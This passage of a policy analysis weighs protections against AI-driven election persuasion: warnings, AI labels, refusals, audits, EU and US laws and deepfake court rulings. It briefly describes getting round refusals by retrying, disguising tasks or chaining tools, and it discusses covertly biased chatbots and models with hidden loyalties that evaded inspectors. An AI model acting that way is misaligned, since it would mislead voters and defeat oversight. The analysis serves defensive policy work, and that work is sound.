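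Together, the warnings reduced opinion change by 48.1%, with a plausible range of 36.8% to 59.5%. Averaging the reductions directly gives 2.06 points. This is a better estimate than half of the comparison groups' average change of 8.42 points, because the chatbots were much more persuasive on some subjects than on others.

The warning may have prevented more than 48% of the persuasion. The change in the comparison group includes small shifts that some people would have made even without an argument. If 2 points of an 8-point change would have happened anyway, a warning that removes 4 points has prevented 4 of the 6 points of persuasion, or two thirds. But warned participants may have wanted to show that the chatbot had not fooled them, which would make the warning look more effective than it was.

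The participants' trust in AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100 relative to the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is encouraging, because a warning that made people reject everything a chatbot told them would do harm as well as good. But people who still trust AI in general might not believe a particular true statement from it. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning would also make a chatbot less effective at correcting false beliefs, and they recommend studying its effect on beneficial persuasion.

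Participants also read the warning just before the conversation and answered the questions just after it. The experiments don't show how much protection would remain if a voter saw a warning in September and talked to a persuasive chatbot in November, or whether people would stop reading a warning that appeared every day. Velez and colleagues found that persuasive conversations seldom arise in ordinary use, so a warning on every conversation would mostly appear when nobody was trying to persuade anyone.

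Somebody also has to deliver it. A campaign that runs a deceptive chatbot won't add an honest warning. Schools, election offices and news organisations could give one, but if only 30% of users remembered it when they needed it, and it worked as well as in the experiments, the total reduction would be about:

0.30 × 48% ≈ 14%

### Why labels did less

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested a similar-sounding measure, which is to tell readers that a message was written by AI. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model wrote it, another that a human policy expert did, and a third was told nothing about the author. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the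 AI label did not reduce this effect.

The AI label had no detectable effect on persuasion, although 94.6% of those who saw it believed it. Participants who saw the label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw none, with a plausible range from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. The label therefore reduced persuasion by at most about 18% (1.73 ÷ 9.74), well below the plausible range for the warning. It also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they would share it. Older people, though, responded less well to an AI author than to a human one.

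The label identified the author, while the warning explained that the author might be trying to persuade people by leaving things out. Learning that an AI wrote a sound argument gives people little reason to reject it, and the word "expert" may even have made the label flattering. But people who suspect that an argument is one-sided have a reason to look for what is missing.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments differed in other ways. Gallegos and colleagues used a single written message about issues on which few people held firm views, while Orchinik and Rand used conversations with newer models on more contested subjects. A direct test would use the same chatbot on the same issue and randomly give participants the label, the warning, both or neither.

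Earlier research on labels is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews one experiment in which people judged the same arguments significantly less persuasive with an AI label than with a human label. In another, the label did little to reduce persuasiveness when the AI had matched the message to the reader's personality. The results may differ partly because some studies ask people how persuasive a message seems instead of measuring whether it changes their minds. Even if labels don't reduce persuasion, voters may have a right to know when they are dealing with AI.

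### When warnings create too much doubt

A protection should help people reject false material without also rejecting true material. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested deepfake warnings that increased doubt about genuine videos without helping people spot fakes.

This side effect can outweigh the benefit if fakes are rare. Suppose a voter sees 100 political videos, of which five are fake, and a warning makes them 15 percentage points more likely to reject any video:

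additional fakes rejected: 5 × 0.15 = 0.75

additional genuine videos rejected: 95 × 0.15 ≈ 14

General advice makes voters more suspicious but no better informed. More specific advice, such as checking whether the election office has confirmed that a polling station is closed, gives them something to do besides doubt everything.

Suspicion of chatbots can cause the same problem. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), some participants read a short message suggesting that ChatGPT was biased towards the party they opposed. ChatGPT then corrected their mistaken beliefs 28% less than it did for participants who had read a neutral message, and they argued back more. A politician who dislikes being fact-checked could use this tactic. It works whether or not the chatbot is biased, which is another reason to have independent tests of bias that voters can trust.

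Orchinik and Rand's warning takes no political side, so it may do less damage. Researchers should test this by giving people the warning before they talk with a chatbot that has accurate information and no hidden aim.

### Comparing the protections

| Protection | Link it breaks | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Deployment | Models handled 90% to 94% of simulated influence operations appropriately | Users can retry, disguise the task or change models |
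| Limits on campaigning | Deployment | Detailed rules, but little evidence of their effect | The company can't see where the text goes |
| Bias checks | Deployment by the company itself | Scores of 95% and 96% for even-handedness | Companies test themselves, mostly with openly political questions |
| Detecting coordination | Receipt | Simulated operators left a clear pattern of re-shares | Real movements can look similar |
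| Watermarks and signed records | Acceptance | Watermarks can survive screenshots | People can strip or avoid them |
| Proof of personhood | Deployment of many accounts | Mostly theoretical | It excludes people, and others can rent out their proof |
| Random invitations and checks on senders | Receipt by pollsters and officials | Statistical reasoning, and checks at one agency | Cost, and real people who use AI to answer |
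| AI labels | Acceptance | No detectable effect among 1,601 people | Knowing the author doesn't reveal the motive |
| Warnings about persuasion | Acceptance | 48% less opinion change among 3,208 people | Nobody knows how long they last or whether they weaken true corrections |

Combining protections helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three protections each independently stop half of all attempts, only one attempt in eight gets through (0.5³). But an operator who runs an altered open-weight model avoids refusals as well as the developer's monitoring and watermarks. Only the protections on platforms, in consultations and among voters are useful against this operator.

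A company that biases its own popular chatbot avoids a different set of protections. It controls the chatbot's safeguards, and it needs no fake accounts, so detecting coordination and requiring proof of personhood don't help. The best defences are outside tests for bias and warnings from someone other than the company.

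## Laws and institutional checks

Companies adopted most of the protections in their models voluntarily, and they can withdraw them. A law also binds companies that would not adopt protections voluntarily, but it gives officials who may be running for re-election power over political speech. The table shows the status of the main rules in early December 2026.

| Rule | Whom it binds | In force? | Demonstrated harm it addresses |
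|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Suppliers and professional users of AI | Yes | Covert persuasion, if it causes significant harm |
| EU duties for AI meant to influence votes | Mainly suppliers of such systems | No, from 2 December 2027 | Campaign chatbots that try to change votes |
| EU transparency duties | Suppliers and professional users | Yes | Deepfakes, and AI accounts posing as people |
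| EU code for general-purpose AI | Companies that signed it | Yes, but voluntary | Models that are good at manipulating people |
| EU political advertising rules | Sponsors, advertising firms and platforms | Yes | Hidden sponsors and targeting |
| US ruling on AI voices in calls | Callers | Yes | The fake Biden robocall |
| US state deepfake laws | Campaigns, or anyone who spreads a deepfake | In 29 states | Fake videos of candidates |
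| California's AI Transparency Act | Large makers of image, video and audio tools | Yes | Fakes with no sign of their origin |

### European rules

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, classifies systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk. Their suppliers will have to assess risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The category excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans canvassing routes. It would include the chatbots that some American campaigns used to change voters' minds by text. It would not include ChatGPT or Grok, because the classification depends on what the supplier intends a system to do, and no company will declare that its general chatbot is meant to win elections. The category therefore misses the case where a company secretly biases a popular chatbot.

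These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. This is a fair reason, since companies can hardly prove that they meet standards that have not been written. But the duties will not apply when France elects a president in April 2027. Systems already on the market in December 2027 will also be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

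The start date for the transparency duties remained 2 August 2026, as the law firm Goodwin points out in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Chatbots must tell people that they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious. Tools that generate content must mark it in a way that software can read, though tools already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply. Professional users must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that no person has reviewed and taken responsibility for. Satirists can disclose a deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission has published guidelines, and there is a voluntary code on marking AI content, according to the law firm Cobalt.

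A commercial network of AI accounts posing as people would break the first of these duties. The fake Irish bulletin would break the rule on deepfakes if its maker worked for a campaign or a business, but purely personal use is exempt. The duties do less to limit persuasion, since labelling an argument as AI-written had no detectable effect on how much it changed people's minds.

A ban in force since February 2025 covers AI that uses deceptive or manipulative techniques to push people into decisions they would not otherwise make, if significant harm is likely. The ban could in principle apply to a secretly biased chatbot, but a breach would be hard to prove. In the eight-week covert experiment, average opinion moved so little that nobody could have identified a user whose decision had changed.

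The companies behind the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code from July 2025, which Meta declined to sign, describes how to do this and lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. Each company sets its own limit for acceptable risk, so two signatories could get the same test result and respond differently.

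Under the Omnibus, the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator, can enter business premises, copy records, question staff, order access to an AI system and appoint independent auditors. These powers apply to the systems it supervises, which include chatbots that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A company that obstructs the office may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it does so. As a check on these powers, the office must publish its decisions and defend them before the Court of Justice if a company challenges them.

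Regulation (EU) 2024/900, which has applied since October 2025, covers paid political advertising whether or not AI made it. Each advertisement must show who paid for it, which election it concerns and whether the sponsor targeted particular people. Sponsors from outside the EU may not advertise in the three months before a vote. The rules don't cover unpaid posts, so they would not have applied to the Irish video or to most AI swarms. Google and Meta stopped taking political advertisements in the EU rather than comply. European campaigns therefore lost YouTube advertisements, which looked cheaper than chatbots, and may now have more reason to try chatbots.

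### American rules

The Federal Communications Commission responded to the Biden robocall within weeks, ruling in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone calls. Callers who use one therefore generally need the recipient's consent first. The ruling applies equally to true and false messages, which avoids disputes over who decides what is true. The commission later fined the operative behind the robocall $6 million under older rules against faking a caller's number.

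Few other federal rules address AI in campaigns. Matthew Shapanka, a lawyer at Covington, warns in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that campaigns and AI developers must work with outdated rules written for other problems. States have filled part of the gap. According to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026), 29 states had election-deepfake laws in effect in August, and courts had permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year.

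Most states require a label instead of banning deepfakes, and many of their laws apply only in the last 60 to 120 days before a vote, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Labeling laws are easier to defend than bans, but they depend on campaigns to comply. Most of the AI-made advertisements that researchers identified in the 2026 campaign had no disclaimer, though some ran in states that require none or used AI in ways the laws don't cover.

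State laws could also disappear. Public Citizen reports in *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* that the Trump administration and some Republicans in Congress have tried to override state AI laws without putting meaningful federal rules in their place. The group campaigns for deepfake laws, so it is not neutral.

California's AI Transparency Act regulates AI tools rather than the people who use them. A company with more than a million monthly users must embed provenance data in the images, video and audio its tools make, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool for checking files. From January 2027, large platforms will have to look for this data and show it to users. That should help voters who wouldn't think to check a picture, but the act doesn't cover text, such as forged comments or messages from persuasive chatbots.

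### Why courts rejected two deepfake laws

California passed two further laws in September 2024. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove certain election deepfakes that users reported, and AB 2839 allowed lawsuits against people who spread such deepfakes. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Judge John Mendez struck down AB 2655 in August 2025. According to the Pew Research Center (2025), he based his decision on Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

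AB 2839 failed because of the First Amendment, the constitutional protection of free speech. A law that restricts political speech because of its content has to pass strict scrutiny, which means that the state must have a compelling reason and must use the least restrictive measure that would work. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) accepts that California had a compelling reason, citing the Biden robocall among other evidence. But Mendez found three main problems with the law:

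- Its reach was too wide. Anyone who received a deepfake could sue, even if it had harmed nobody, and the law covered false content that hurt a candidate but not false content that helped one.
- Satirists had to add a disclaimer, which in many videos would have filled the screen. Mendez wrote that this would "kill the joke".
- Its wording was too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm her chances. The state's own lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the parody of Kamala Harris that had started the case.

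Mendez thought California could have relied on existing laws, such as defamation law, or on fact-checking. The challengers' expert had said that X's user-written Community Notes and the chatbot Grok already work at scale. Later evidence weakens this argument, since most chatbots failed the Brennan Center's test with AI-made fakes, and some AI tools repeated the false story about James Talarico.

Hawaii's law applied from February of each election year until the general election and punished people who recklessly spread deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted. In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Hawaii also accepted the state's reason for the law but rejected its method. Nothing in the record showed that lawmakers had considered less restrictive options. The experts on both sides named counter-speech and better digital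 literacy as alternatives, but disagreed about how well they work.

Neither ruling settles the question nationwide. California appealed in September 2025, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents one of the challengers. The page listed no decision as of August 2026.

Minnesota's ban remains in force for now because a challenger waited too long. Mary Franson, a state legislator, voted for the law in 2023 and asked a court to block it 16 months later. The US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026) upholds the lower court's refusal to do so, without deciding whether the law is constitutional. The court also concluded that the law doesn't cover videos labelled as parody, because a reasonable viewer would not take them for real. But Elon Musk and then Franson shared the Harris parody without saying it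 was a parody, and a governor and a senator apparently found it realistic. X is challenging the same law, but according to FindLaw it lost one part of its case in December 2025 because it lacked legal standing.

### Preventing deception or protecting speech

Supporters of restrictions argue mainly from timing. Public Citizen's *Tracker* warns that a deepfake could appear hours before a vote, when nobody has time to debunk it. A defamation suit would come months too late, and damages paid to a candidate don't give voters another election. Correcting the fake may not be enough either, because the correction has to reach the same people. Suppose a fake reaches 100,000 voters and convinces 5% of them to stay at home. If a correction reaches 40% of those voters and convinces 90% of the ones it reaches, the number who still stay at home is:

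5,000 × (1 − 0.40 × 0.90) = 3,200

Opponents reply that officials would be judging speech about themselves and their rivals. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, publicly denounced the Harris parody and later signed the laws that its maker challenged in court. A governor with worse motives could silence critics who can't afford a lawyer by suing them throughout a campaign, even if every suit failed. One challenger in Hawaii had already decided not to post AI images mocking her governor. Voters are also harmed if fear of a lawsuit keeps true or satirical material from them.

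Opponents of broad bans such as California's have the better case, because a law that depends on predicting how voters will react gives officials too much discretion. Supporters have a much stronger case for banning false information about when and where to vote, because election offices can easily check such claims and a correction is useless once the polls have closed. Mendez himself suggested a law limited to facts of this kind.

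Even that may be difficult. Minnesota bans statements about voting that the speaker knows to be false and intends to keep someone from voting. An activist group challenged the ban so it could keep arguing that people who have left prison but are still under supervision may not vote, although a state law says they may. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects such statements. The judges noted that fraud laws require someone to have acted on the lie, while Minnesota's law doesn't. However, the group was disputing what the state constitution means, which is different from inventing a polling date. A ban limited to lies about plain facts, with penalties only if the lie misled someone, would probably have a better chance of surviving in court, but it would apply only after the damage was done.

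Researchers could provide evidence that was missing from these cases. A state has to show that milder measures would fail, and showing that deepfakes look convincing doesn't establish this. A more useful experiment would have volunteers in a mock election watch a fake report about a closed polling station. Some would then see a correction from the election office, others a label on the video, and others nothing. If the correction undid nearly all the harm among those who saw it, the state should work on spreading corrections faster. If it failed even among those who saw it, the argument for restricting the fake would be stronger.

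### Checks on larger threats

Most of these rules deal with a single message, product or advertisement. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that existing AI laws provide few tools against harms that appear only when many uses of AI are combined. For example, a million people could each use AI to write one honest comment to an agency. None of them would break a rule, but officials could no longer treat a carefully argued letter as a sign that its author cared enough to spend an evening writing it.

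The evidence on concentrated power has the same gap. Nobody has demonstrated an AI-enabled coup or a fully capable secret loyalty, and waiting for proof could leave it too late to act. The best checks to adopt early are therefore those that impose little burden if the threat never appears and are hard for a government to misuse.

Independent audits of chatbots meet this standard fairly well. A regulator would pay several outside laboratories to ask ordinary questions through ordinary accounts during a campaign, without telling the company which accounts. They would count how often an answer contained a political argument that the user had not asked for. Suppose this happens in 1% of a normal chatbot's answers and 2% of a biased one's. The uncertainty in the difference depends on the number of questions put to each version:

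500 questions each: √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 500 + 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.8 percentage points

5,000 questions each: √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 5,000 + 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 0.24 percentage points

The smaller audit would often miss a difference of one percentage point, and the larger one would almost always find it. If two laboratories independently found the same bias, it would be reasonable to inspect the company's instructions and training. A government could abuse this system by defining its own opinions as neutral and punishing companies whose chatbots gave other answers. Auditors should therefore publish their questions afterwards and have no power to dictate answers, and opposition parties should choose some of the questions.

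Audits for hidden loyalties need much deeper access, since the inspectors who could only talk to a model failed to find its concealed goal. Legislatures could refuse to buy AI for the army, police or courts unless inspectors had seen its internal workings and training records. A gap in those records, or behaviour that repeatedly favoured one person, should stop the purchase until someone explained it. But a president who appointed all the inspectors could have them approve a model loyal to the president and reject its competitors. Separate inspection teams answering to the legislature and the courts would make this harder. Even honest inspectors could miss a hidden loyalty, so passing an inspection would not prove that a model had none.

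Rules on government and military use are the most important check on a coup. The AI Act doesn't supply them, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Legislatures could require that AI obey the law over any individual's orders, and that several officials approve any use of force against citizens. They could also have systems tested with unlawful orders before deployment, and withhold funding from any that carried them out. It would also help to keep records of decisions and to buy from more than one supplier so that no single company's model runs the whole state, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend. A ruling party could still write itself an emergency exception, or use the records to find and dismiss officials who refused an order. Courts should therefore control access to the records, and emergency exceptions should expire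 within days unless the legislature renews them.

Sharing access to the strongest systems would reduce the advantage of anyone plotting in secret. A law could require developers to give auditors, courts and opposition parties supervised access once an internal model scores well above anything on the market. Wider access also makes theft and misuse more likely, so a regulator should limit it to defensive work, such as checking government software. The greatest risk is that the government decides who counts as trustworthy or ends access altogether, as happened temporarily after the US export-control order of June 2026. Legislatures should name in advance the institutions entitled to access, so that a president can't remove the opposition from the list during a crisis.

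Employees may notice a plot before testing reveals it. Since January 2026, California has protected some employees of leading AI companies who report catastrophic dangers, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage from a single incident. An engineer who discovered that a chatbot was quietly favouring a candidate might not be protected. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but an employee would first have to work out whether the bias broke the act. A broader law could name election manipulation and hidden loyalties. A documented report should trigger an inspection rather than a penalty, because a rival company could plant a false one. Employees also need a choice of whom to tell, since the plotters may control the office that receives the report.

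Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory, backed by the United Nations, to address influence operations that cross borders. Platforms and AI companies would send it anonymised signs of coordination, and civil society groups would add their own reports. The observatory would issue quick warnings, rank incidents by its confidence about their origin and by the likely harm, and keep a public database. Member states, independent technologists, engineers and civil society groups would have seats on the governing board.

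The observatory would help because each company sees only the operations on its own service. But some member states run influence operations themselves. In their paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues describe how digital influence in Ethiopia can become part of organised, state-led efforts to control political narratives. A government like that could use a seat on the observatory's board to have genuine protesters declared a swarm. The observatory should therefore publish its evidence, let the people it accuses reply, and have no power to remove anything. Barring member states from voting on individual incidents would make it safer still.

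### Turning a demonstration into a standing test

A demonstration shows that something was possible on one day. A standing test repeats the measurement on each new model, and the law or a binding standard says in advance what happens if the result is too high. Schroeder and colleagues want the most advanced models to undergo standard persuasion tests, with published scores, before release. They also want realistic simulations of swarms to check platforms' detection systems before each election. Publishing a score leaves everyone free to ignore it, so a standing test needs more:

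1. Harm: the regulator states the threat model and which link in it the test covers.
2. Procedure: independent researchers fix the requests, the number of participants and the length of conversations. They keep some questions secret and include the same older model every time.
3. Comparison: they measure what people can do without AI.
4. Threshold: the regulator sets it before anyone sees the results.
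5. Response: the rule says what the company must do above the threshold, and by when.
6. Review: the company can appeal to a court, and the test lapses unless the legislature renews it.

The Brennan Center's requests for fake election evidence would be fairly easy to turn into a regular test. Testers could send each image tool 200 requests a month, some of them new. If a tool complied with more than 5%, the company would have 14 days to improve its safeguards before a second test. The list should include requests that pass material from one tool to another, because testers got around partial safeguards that way.

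Persuasion is harder. Suppose a regulator acts when a conversation moves opinion by more than 15 points on a 100-point scale, and only when the whole range of uncertainty lies above 15. Suppose also that a new model's true effect is 18 points and that individual changes have a standard deviation of 25. The typical result would be:

1,000 people in each group: 18 ± 1.96 × 25 × √(2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 15.8 to 20.2

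100 people in each group: 18 ± 1.96 × 25 × √(2 ÷ 100) ≈ 11.1 to 24.9

The larger study would usually trigger action and the smaller one usually would not, so a company could avoid action by running a small study. The rule should set a minimum study size or require the company to show that the whole range lies below 15.

The response to a high persuasion score should also fit the harm. A ban on highly persuasive models would block even those that change minds with accurate arguments. It would be better to check the model's accuracy, audit it for bias more often and warn users before political conversations.

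American courts might object even to a law requiring companies to publish test scores. The California and Hawaii judgments both cite an earlier appeals ruling that transparency rules must pass strict scrutiny if they compel non-commercial speech. But a company's test results may count as commercial information, and there is some sign that judges will allow disclosure rules like this. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* describes a California law that makes AI companies disclose what they trained their models on. A district court refused xAI's request to block the law, and xAI has appealed.

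Officials could also abuse a threshold to silence a chatbot that criticizes the government. They could lower the threshold a month before the vote or order a sudden retest with hostile questions. The regulator should have to finalize the test and its threshold well before the campaign begins, and only a court should be able to take a chatbot offline during the campaign.
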